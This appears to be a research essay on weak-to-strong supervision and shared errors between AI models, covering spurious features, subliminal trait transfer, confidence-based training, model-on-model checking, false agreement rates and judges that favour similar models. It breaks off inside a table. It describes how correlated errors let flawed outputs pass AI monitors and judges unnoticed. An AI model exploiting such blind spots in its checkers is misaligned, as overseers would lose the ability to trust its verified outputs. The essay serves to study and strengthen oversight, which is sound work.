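Subliminal learning and reliance on grass are both ways for a student to pick up something undesirable from another model's outputs, but they work differently. Grass is visible in the photographs and the pseudolabels follow it, so any student that can detect grass can learn the rule, even if it comes from another developer and has different weights. A person who suspected the background could also check the labels against it. In subliminal learning, the number sequences contain nothing about cats, so reading them wouldn't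 reveal the preference for cats.

In subliminal learning, shared weights help transmit a trait that the student didn't have. With a shared spurious feature, however, common pretraining may have made the student favor the feature before it saw any pseudolabels, which then either fail to correct this preference or strengthen it.

Subliminal learning is also strongest when the supervisor and student start from the same weights, which is impossible in most weak-to-strong experiments because the two models differ in size. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with number sequences, only 18% of runs between two sizes of Pythia beat every control, and the median increase in those runs was 1.9 points. These results are thus a reason for caution about training a model on the outputs of a close copy, but they are only weak evidence about how a small supervisor passes a visible feature to a larger student.

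### The experiment that is missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted one spurious feature and varied only how closely related the two models' pretraining is. Liu and colleagues used real spurious features, but their image models differ in architecture and training method as well as data. Tang and colleagues varied pretraining carefully but studied preferences, not features that mislead a classifier. The checkpoints that Yao and colleagues tested differ in how much pretraining the student has had, which isn't the same as how similar that pretraining is to the supervisor's.

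Such an experiment seems feasible with small open models. Researchers could pretrain a small supervisor model and a large student model on each of two corpora, using the same architecture and amount of training for both corpora. Each supervisor would then label data for both students, so two of the four supervisor-student pairs would share a corpus.

The task could be to decide whether a product review is positive, and the planted feature could be a date at the start of the review. In the supervisors' training data, 95% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative ones would begin with a date. Each supervisor would then label a larger pool of reviews, and both students would train on the same pseudolabels. The researchers would then show each student new reviews twice, once with a date and once without, and count how often its answer changed.

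Suppose the answers changed this often:

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 30% | 18% |
| Supervisor B | 24% | 28% |

The pairs with a common corpus average 29% and the others 21%, so sharing a corpus would add 8 percentage points. This comparison largely cancels other differences between the models. If supervisor A relied more heavily on dates, both numbers in its row would rise, and if student A picked up dates more easily, both numbers in its column would. If the two averages were about equal, choosing a supervisor with different pretraining data would provide little protection against this feature.

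Two more groups of students would help explain any difference. One would train on clean labels, with dates equally common in positive and negative reviews, to measure how much each student relies on dates without the supervisor's influence. The other would train on true labels with the same number of errors added at random, to separate the effect of a misleading pattern from that of inaccurate labels.

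The prompt experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that students will copy a sufficiently obvious cue whatever their pretraining, while no student will learn a cue it can't detect. In either case the four pairs would look the same, so researchers should test several features, from subtle to obvious. They could also add reviews to corpus A in which dates usually accompany praise, leave this association out of corpus B, and see whether dates become more salient to models trained on A.

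A separate version could test shared starting weights using models of equal size, with a supervisor that is weaker because it was trained on fewer labels. Each comparison would need several training runs. Tang and colleagues found that swapping the teacher and student could greatly change how much transferred, even between models of the same size and architecture. They also had to train replacements for some published Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights but did not, so anyone running the experiment should check the weights first.

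## What can break a shared reliance

If the supervisor and the student both favor the background, we can judge any remedy by the information it adds that the two models do not already share. More pseudolabels add no such information, as one line of algebra shows.

### Why pseudolabels cannot reveal a common error

Let f be the correct output, as before, and suppose every supervisor makes the same error h as well as an error of its own. Li and Cai point out that the pseudolabels would be identical if the correct output were f + h and the supervisors made only their own errors. For example, suppose every supervisor outputs c + 0.4s plus a quirk of its own, where c is the animal and s is the background. These outputs fit two cases: either the right answer depends only on the animal and the supervisors all misuse the background, or the background really matters and they are right to use it. Subtracting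 one supervisor's output from another's cancels the 0.4s term, so their disagreements depend only on their quirks and can't show which case holds.

Averaging supervisors doesn't remove their shared error either. If their quirks are independent and each has a variance of 0.09, the average of m supervisors has a risk of 0.16 + 0.09/m. Ten supervisors reduce the risk from 0.25 to 0.169, but adding more can't bring it below 0.16.

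In the cow and camel example, people already know that grass doesn't make an animal a cow, which rules out the second possibility. The problem is serious in tasks where nobody knows which features should count.

Li and Cai construct two cases to show that the missing information can reverse a practical decision. The features u, z and v are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the student represents u and z but not v. In both cases, one supervisor outputs 2u + z + v and the other outputs −2u + z − v, so the students trained on them are also the same in both cases. The correct output is 0.5u + v in the first case and −0.5u − v in the second.

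| | Correct output 0.5u + v | Correct output −0.5u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of a student trained on its labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weight on the first supervisor when mixing the two | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training a student on the first supervisor's labels hurts in one case and helps considerably in the other. Without clean labels, any method for predicting whether training will help will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases, even with unlimited unlabeled data. Mixing the supervisors equally is the safest choice, and it carries 0.25 extra risk in both cases.

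Both supervisors' outputs contain the feature z, but neither version of the truth does, so z is an error they share. Any mixture of the outputs whose weights add up to one keeps all of z. Even with the best weights, the student has a risk of 2, of which 1 comes from z and 1 from v, which the student can't represent. Training the same student on clean labels would give a risk of 1.

### What clean labels can settle

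Li and Cai also calculate how many clean labels different decisions require. The number needed to tell whether a student will beat a given supervisor grows with the noise in the clean labels and with the inverse square of the margin, which is the distance from the borderline. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels. In simulations with a 10% chance of any wrong verdict, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough for either 2 or 256 supervisors when the question was the same for all of them. When the questions were independent, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

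Choosing how to weight the supervisors also takes fairly few clean labels. With m supervisors, n clean labels and label noise of variance σ², the extra risk from imperfect weights is on the order of σ²(m − 1)/n. With five supervisors, a noise variance of 1 and 200 clean labels, this is about 0.02. The number of features in the student's representation doesn't affect this extra risk, because the clean labels are only used to choose between a few candidate students.

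But choosing between candidates cannot remove an error that all of them contain. For that, the clean labels have to train or correct the student itself, which usually takes more of them because the student has many more weights than there are supervisors. Li and Cai compare weighted pseudolabels with training on the clean labels alone. The pseudolabels are better when clean labels are scarce, and their advantage ends at roughly:

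n = σ² × (D − k) / R

D is the effective number of features the student has to learn, k is the number of independent differences between the candidate students, and R is the avoidable risk that remains under the best weights. With σ² = 1, D = 100 and k = 4, the advantage ends at about 2,400 clean labels if R is 0.04, and at about 600 if R is 0.16. The larger the shared error, the fewer clean labels it takes before it makes sense to ignore the supervisors. The comparison assumes that researchers use the clean labels only to choose the weights. A method that also corrected the chosen student could do better, but the theory doesn't cover it.

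Which examples receive clean labels matters as much as how many do. A correct label for a camel on grass is evidence against the background rule, but no number of correct labels for cows on grass would be, because both rules predict them. If camels on grass make up 1% of the pool, 100 randomly chosen photographs will include none of them 37% of the time. Li and Cai prove that random labeling can leave a large error for this reason, even when the overall statistics of the supervisors' predictions look harmless.

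### Rewarding the student's own confidence

The best-known remedy uses no clean labels at all. In 2023, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradict the pseudolabels. The student in effect trains towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The researchers set the rounding cutoff so that half of each batch counts as positive, which keeps the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time.

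On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. With small students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Related confidence losses failed when one class was much more common than the other.

The extra term contains no information from outside the two models. It only shifts influence from the supervisor to the student, so whether it helps depends on what the student already predicts. Suppose α is 0.75, the rounding cutoff is 50%, and the photograph shows a camel on grass. The table gives the probability of "cow", the wrong answer.

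| Supervisor | Student's current prediction | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 95% |
| 30% | 70% | 83% |

In the first row, the student's prediction follows the animal, and the loss keeps it from learning the supervisor's mistake. In the second row, both models follow the background, and the target is more confident in the wrong answer than either of them. In the last row, the supervisor is right, but the student's wrong prediction outweighs the correct label in the target. With α at 0.75, the target for a single photograph is always on the side of the student's current answer, whatever the supervisor predicts. Correct pseudolabels can therefore correct the student on such photographs mainly in early training, when α is still low.

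The large gain in PGR is good evidence that the biggest students already tended towards the right answers on those tasks. It doesn't show what would happen if the supervisor and student both tended to rely on the same spurious feature.

In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) give a theory of when training a classifier to be more confident removes its reliance on a spurious feature. They start with a classifier trained on labeled data in which the feature predicts the label. They then train it to make more confident predictions on unlabeled data in which the feature is independent of the label. Their loss, e^(−|score|), is close to zero when the score is far from zero in either direction.

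A simplified version shows the idea. Let the score be b × c + a × s, where c is the animal and s is the background, both ±1 and independent of each other. The average loss is then:

average loss = e^(−larger weight) × cosh(smaller weight)

The function cosh is smallest at zero, so the loss falls as the larger weight grows and as the smaller one shrinks. If training holds the overall size of the weights fixed, it strengthens whichever feature has the larger weight and removes the other. Of the students compared earlier, the one that outputs 0.54c + 0.08s would end up using only the animal, and the one that outputs 0.3c + 0.4s would end up using only the background.

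Chen and colleagues prove the favorable result for more realistic data, in which the animal is represented by several well-separated clusters. The starting classifier must already be fairly accurate on the new data and rely only slightly on the spurious feature. Even a fairly accurate classifier can fail if it already classifies most examples with near certainty. Those examples hardly influence training, so a small uncertain group can push the classifier towards the spurious feature. Their experiments with altered handwritten digits and celebrity portraits also confirmed that an accurate start was necessary.

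The new information in this method comes from the second set of data. In photographs where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the score depends only on the sum of the two weights, so greater confidence favors neither feature. Photographs with mixed backgrounds separate the two features, even without labels, but this only helps a student that already favors the animal.

### Retraining on confident examples

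Liu and colleagues use the student's confidence to choose which pseudolabels to keep. Their method needs no labels for the background.

1. Train the student on all the pseudolabels in the usual way.
2. Rank the examples by the student's confidence and keep a fixed share of the most confident ones.
3. Retrain the student on these examples and their pseudolabels, with a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels.

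The loss in the last step is generalized cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the pseudolabel, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss. It helps by multiplying the usual gradient by p^q, which limits the influence of labels to which the student gives low probability. With q = 0.5, a label given 90% probability keeps 95% of its usual influence, while one given 1% keeps 10%.

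Liu and colleagues tested the method on their four image datasets, both with a supervisor trained on balanced data and a skewed pool, and with a supervisor trained on skewed data and a balanced pool. Average accuracy improved over ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved a supervisor trained on skewed data and a pair that included the MAE model. The table gives the average improvement relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

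| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | not defined |

When the supervisor was skewed and the pool was balanced, selecting confident examples mattered much more than the special loss. On Waterbirds, retraining on the whole pool instead of the confident examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while returning to the usual loss lowered it by 2.4.

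The selection keeps almost only majority examples here. The student does better on minority pictures, such as a waterbird on land, after retraining with fewer of them, probably because many of the dropped pictures had wrong labels. But the selection also removes the minority pictures that the supervisor labeled correctly, which could have taught the student to ignore the background. In the majority pictures that remain, the bird and the background predict the same label, and the student's pretrained features largely determine which of the two it uses.

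Like the confidence loss, this method gives the student's pretraining more influence. The improvements suggest that these image models represent the objects well enough to benefit. A student that found the background easier to use would probably also be most confident on the typical pictures, and retraining on them would do little to reduce its reliance on the background. Liu and colleagues designed the method for mismatched data and didn't test it when the supervisor and the pool are both skewed, although a shared reliance would arise more naturally in that setting.

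Similar ideas have had less success with language models. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the pseudolabels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Generalized cross-entropy, stronger weight decay, dropout and LoRA didn't help. These tests were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues selected examples by the supervisor's confidence, while Liu and colleagues use the student's, so the findings don't directly contradict the results on images. But none of these techniques adds information about which feature is correct.

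### Retraining the last layer on clean labels

A small set of clean labels does add such information, and retraining only the model's final layer on them may be enough. Retraining that layer changes how much weight each feature gets but leaves the features themselves unchanged.

The earlier example, in which pretraining encoded the background three times as strongly as the animal, shows why this can work. Suppose we reset the final layer to zero and retrain it on clean labels, with equal numbers of cows and camels on each background. Training changes the background's weight in proportion to the average, over all photographs, of the remaining error times the background's number. In the balanced set, the positive and negative contributions cancel, so the weight stays at zero and the layer learns to use only the animal, however strongly pretraining encoded the background.

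This requires the model's features to still represent the animal after training on flawed pseudolabels. The earlier result from Burns and colleagues is encouraging, since fine-tuning on pseudolabels raised the accuracy of a readout trained on true labels from 72% to 78%. They relate this to a 2023 study of spurious features by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned on biased data gave very biased answers, yet their internal features represented the correct concept surprisingly well.

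Burns and colleagues suggest a two-stage method based on this. Ordinary fine-tuning on pseudolabels would first make the correct concept easier to read from the features, and a simpler method would then find it. But if the second stage also relied on pseudolabels, a readout could find the background just as easily. The 78% result depended on true labels, and the experiment did not test how few would be enough. A final layer can have thousands of weights, so many rules will usually fit a handful of examples.

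The features may also be worse in other cases. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that training on a shortcut can make a network's deeper layers lose information about the core feature, and no final layer can recover that information.

People who can't judge ordinary examples may still be able to construct examples with known answers. If both models might be mistaking tidy, well-commented code for safe code, an engineer could insert a security flaw into tidy code and make simple, safe code look messy. These examples break the link between tidiness and safety, and the engineer can label them without judging a million lines of code. This only works for features that somebody already suspects, and inserted flaws may differ from natural ones in ways that a model can learn to recognize.

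### Supervisors with different training

Another option is to add a supervisor that doesn't share the error. Li and Cai give an exact condition for when a new supervisor can help. It depends on the transmitted errors, the parts of the supervisors' errors that the student learns. Let E be the transmitted error of the best current mixture and N that of the new supervisor. With weights that can't be negative, the new supervisor helps only if:

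average of (E × N) < average of E²

Suppose the current mixture has an error of 0.4s, so its risk is 0.16. A new supervisor with an error of 0.4s + 0.1c has a risk of 0.17, almost as low, but adding it doesn't lower the mixture's risk because it misuses the background just as much. A supervisor with an error of 0.6c has a higher risk of 0.36, yet giving it 31% of the weight lowers the mixture's risk to 0.11. A less accurate supervisor can therefore be more useful, provided its error comes from a different feature.

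The condition depends on the supervisors' errors, which are unknown without clean labels. Different pretraining is at best an indirect sign that two supervisors misuse different features. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, for example, students copied about the same share of their supervisor's errors whether or not the two models were from the same family. If every developer's training text associates tidy code with safe code, a supervisor from another developer may well have learned the same association.

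Intermediate supervisors are even less likely to break a shared reliance. Burns and colleagues tested them on chess puzzles by placing two models of intermediate size between the smallest supervisor and the final student, with each model learning from the labels of the one before it. This improved PGR, especially for large students, but in early tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all at predicting people's preferences. All the models came from the same series, so a misleading feature that they all tend to rely on could pass through every step.

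### Critics in place of labelers

A label carries very little information, but a written comment can mention something the student has overlooked, such as the camel's hump. The student may know how to use that hint even if the critic could not have answered the question.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML. In their method, a strong model answers a question, a weak model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The weak critic was a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 model in the first two tests below and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the third. The strong models were larger models from the same families.

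| Test | Strong model alone | After a weak critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The mathematics result amounts to two more correct answers out of 60, and the weak model alone scored only 40% on those problems. So a critic can apparently help with problems it often can't solve.

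Jin and colleagues tested whether critique quality matters by reusing critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The next table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Test | No critique | Ordinary critiques | Harmful critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74.8% | 77.3% | 68.2% |
| IFEval | 72.3% | 84.6% | 81.6% |

On the science questions, a misleading critique was worse than none. On IFEval, the model scored well above its original result even after a harmful critique, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique, so it is unclear how much the critic contributed on IFEval.

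They also trained strong models to answer as they would after receiving a critique. The same model acts as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the critique. Training moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of the last round of training.

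In this training, Jin and colleagues kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, which they checked for every training question. The method therefore adds clean labels as well as a critic, and the labels may be responsible for much of the screening against a shared error. Without the correctness check, a critic that also treats tidy code as safe would be unlikely to flag tidy but unsafe code. Every critic also belonged to the same family as the model it criticized, so the experiments don't show whether a critic with different training would catch more errors.

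### Eliciting answers without labels

The remaining option is unsupervised elicitation, which uses no labels from people or weaker models. It aims to draw out what a pretrained model already represents as true. One method, contrast-consistent search, presents each claim to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's internal activity along which the two versions receive opposite and confident scores. Another method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another.

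Both methods look for properties that a set of true answers should have, but answers based on a misleading feature can have them too. Labeling every green photograph "cow" and every beige one "camel" is consistent, confident and highly predictable.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature is more salient than truth. They used Llama 3.1 8B without any training after pretraining. In one test, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, so the character's opinion carried no information about which was right. The accuracy of most methods still fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed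 most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its grammatical tense did so by less than 2.

The results were worse when the misleading feature was part of the material. On statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, the prompt asked whether each statement was true. Every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, except for a group of methods that combined many separate readouts of the model. On comments from a news site, most methods followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. The researchers had even used true labels to decide which end of each unsupervised readout meant "true", an advantage unavailable in real applications.

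Combining many readouts helped in some tests, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't measure how often a student would follow the wrong feature. The results do cast doubt on whether a student's own confidence is a safe guide. In another test, the methods were about as confident about political value judgments, which have no agreed right answer, as about mathematics.

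An earlier experiment shows the opposite problem, in which the desired concept is not salient at all. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Internal coherence maximization did no better than random guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems corresponds to this rule. Even a few labeled examples could have revealed the rule.

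Canavan and colleagues also trained a readout on correctly labeled comparisons between numbers, an easier task, then used it on harder material. They tested it on recognizing malicious computer commands, against unsupervised methods whose training examples were almost all safe. With Llama 3.1 70B, the readout ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, while no unsupervised method exceeded 75%. With the smaller 8B model, the readout reached only 67%. On the PolitiFact statements, it followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did. Comparisons between numbers have no political content, so correct labels for them could not teach the readout to ignore politics.

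## What shared errors do when one model checks another

Developers also use one model to check another model's answers or code and decide whether to accept them. The check helps only when the second model rejects something the first got wrong. If both models accept the same false claim, the error passes the check without a warning.

### The false-agreement rate

Gorbett and colleagues call this event false agreement, and they calculate how often it happens from three numbers. Consider only claims that are false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of these claims that each model wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors. Then:

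false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula follows from coding each model's verdict on a false claim as 1 if the model accepts it and 0 if not. The product of the two codes is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average product is the false-agreement rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. The first term of the formula is therefore the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

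Suppose a model wrongly accepts 5% of false claims and its checker wrongly accepts 10%. The table gives the false-agreement rate and the share of the model's errors that the checker catches, for several correlations between the two models' errors.

| Error correlation | False agreement | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

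The last row is the worst case, because the two models can't be wrong together more often than the more accurate one is wrong. At these fixed error rates, false agreement can vary tenfold, so the accuracy of two models is a poor predictor of how well one will check the other.

The middle rows use the average correlations from Gorbett and colleagues, 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In this example, switching to a checker from another family would remove almost a quarter of the false agreement if the new checker were as accurate as the old one.

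### Fifteen models judging the same claims

The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged claims from five datasets, which included short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about a passage and the sentiment of film reviews. The models judged these fixed claims without seeing each other's answers.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The first was the text output, measured as the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a probe, a linear readout of the model's internal activity, trained on claims with known answers. They tried mass-mean probes, which use the difference between the average activity on true claims and on false ones, and logistic probes, which use logistic regression.

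Reading a model's internal activity might reveal mistakes that its text hides. Pairs of text outputs falsely agreed on 30.2% of false claims, largely because many of the models said "Yes" too readily. When the researchers adjusted the cutoffs so that text outputs and mass-mean probes, which read internal activity, accepted equally many claims, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for probes.

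Almost all of this improvement came from higher accuracy. The independent part of false agreement fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The error correlation was about the same, at 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes. The comparison also favors the probes, because they were trained on labeled claims and the outputs were not.

### Why another family helped so little

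People often recommend choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reliably lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

| Probe | Pairs | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
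| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, so these two models could appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which raised false agreement in those pairs. Without them, same-family and cross-family pairs had nearly the same accuracy. False agreement then fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic ones. The drop with mass-mean probes was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

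These probes wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so even independent errors would often have coincided. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, and reducing that half by a fifth lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

Correlation matters relatively more when both models are very accurate. Suppose each wrongly accepts 1% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.01% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.3 this rises to about 0.3%. Nearly all of the false agreement comes from correlation. The finding that a checker from a different family hardly helps may therefore not hold for checkers much more accurate than these probes.

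Choosing a checker only for its low correlation can increase false agreement. On the short factual statements, the least correlated pair had weaker models, so its false-agreement rate was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. In the example with error rates of 5% and 10%, a checker from another family would lose its whole advantage if it wrongly accepted about 16% of false claims instead of 10%.

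### Evidence in favor of crossing families

Checking another model's answer may differ from judging a claim from a dataset. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied the first, more typical case in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks that included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The checker received a problem and another model's answer, reasoned about them, and called the answer correct or incorrect.

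Verifier gain measures the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's original accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 60% of problems right, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct and the gain is 22 points. If the checker shares more of the solver's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, it accepts 24 wrong answers and the gain falls to 9 points. In tests where solvers kept trying until the checker accepted an answer, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

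Lu and colleagues found that, for the strongest models, the gain from checking was largest when the solver came from another family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Checkers that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The gain also fell as the solver's and checker's answers became more similar.

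This is the best evidence for the usual advice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model family. A strong model's own wrong answers are mostly to questions it finds hard, whereas many wrong answers from weaker models in other families are easy to catch. A strong solver also leaves less room for improvement. A fairer test would give different checkers the same set of wrong answers.

Self-checking may also add little because some models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. If a model has already looked for its mistakes, a second check will find fewer, even if the model isn't biased towards its own reasoning.

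Model family is therefore a rough guide at best. A better guide is how many wrong answers each candidate checker accepts on examples that resemble the real task, although measuring this requires some clean labels.

### Looking for shared contradictions

Researchers can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each model pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false.

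Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but the contradictions only show that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the check can't distinguish them from correct answers.

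More unlabeled data can't close this gap. If we swapped which of the two claims was true, the models' recorded answers would stay the same, but every shared correct answer would become a shared error. Li and Cai's argument about pseudolabels, which fit two versions of the truth equally well, has the same structure. Without labels or further assumptions, we can conclude only that false agreement lies between the rate of shared contradictions and the rate at which both models accept the same claim, and this upper limit is usually too high to be useful.

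The share of false agreements that the check found depended on how the researchers read the models' verdicts. When they used the models' ordinary text outputs, the check found 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from models that answered "Yes" to nearly everything, and the range fell to 30% to 78% after the researchers adjusted the cutoffs. When they used probes trained on both claims of each pair, the check found 5% to 77%. That training makes a model's verdicts more consistent, which leaves fewer contradictions even when the verdicts are wrong.

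A consistency check is probably least useful for errors caused by shared spurious features. Suppose two models must decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, and both rely on the background. If the photograph shows a camel on grass, both will accept "this is a cow" and reject "this is a camel". Each model's answers are wrong but consistent, so the check misses the error. It would detect the error only if the background led a model to accept incompatible claims.

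The check also fails if the claims aren't exact opposites. If both claims in a generated pair are true, accepting both is correct, but the check would count it as an error.

Gorbett and colleagues then tried to identify which of the agreed claims were false. One simple method ranks the agreed claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. Of the 10% with the lowest confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. This ranking worked better on new datasets than a detector trained on false agreements from other datasets. It would miss errors that both models make confidently, and a strong shared cue such as grass might cause such errors.

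### Judges that give similar models higher scores

Researchers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. Mistakes that the judge shares with those models distort its grades even if it has no preference for any particular model.

Suppose a judge has no answer key and counts an answer as correct whenever it matches the judge's own. The judge then makes two kinds of mistake. It gives credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and it withholds credit when the other model is right and the judge is wrong. The error in the score is therefore:

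score − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right

For example, suppose a judge is 80% accurate and a model is 60% accurate on the same 100 questions. The table shows two ways the model might answer the 20 questions the judge gets wrong.

| On the judge's 20 errors | Errors mostly independent | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 12 | 4 |
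| Model gives the same wrong answer | 4 | 10 |
| Model gives another wrong answer | 4 | 6 |
| Score from the judge | 52% | 66% |

The model has the same true accuracy in both columns, but its score rises by 14 points when it shares more of the judge's errors. A model that answered everything correctly would score only 80%.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers as the answer key on their two leaderboards. They chose the most accurate model from each developer or base architecture as a judge and compared the scores it gave other models with their true accuracy. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and underrated models that were more accurate.

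The same arithmetic applies when researchers evaluate a strong student against pseudolabels. If the supervisor is 80% accurate, a student that copies it perfectly scores 100%, while a student that gets every answer right scores 80%. A validation set with only pseudolabels, such as the one EleutherAI used to decide when to stop training, can therefore give a higher score to a student that has copied more of the supervisor's errors.

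Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro in their own words. Nine language models, some of them among the 39, then judged whether each answer was correct, using only their own knowledge. The researchers also asked the questions in their original multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge.

Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could reflect accuracy, since accurate models are more similar to capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. Similarity therefore accounted for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy did not explain.

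In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because a model's multiple-choice accuracy may differ from the accuracy of its written answers. That difference could explain some of the remaining correlation. But the result held for models outside the judge's own family, so leaving that family off a leaderboard doesn't remove the problem.

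### What nine judges are worth

A panel of judges is safer than one unreliable judge when the judges' errors are independent. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions would reach the right majority decision about 90% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far real panels fall short of this. The nine judges came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer.

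To calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth, let k be the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of their errors has variance v × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k. The average of n independent errors has variance v / n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

On the main dataset, the correlation r was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

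The table compares the panel's majority vote with the best single judge, and with a simulation in which each judge keeps its own error pattern but errs independently of the others. SNLI is a similar sentence task. AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot answers is better.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
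|---|---|---|---|---|
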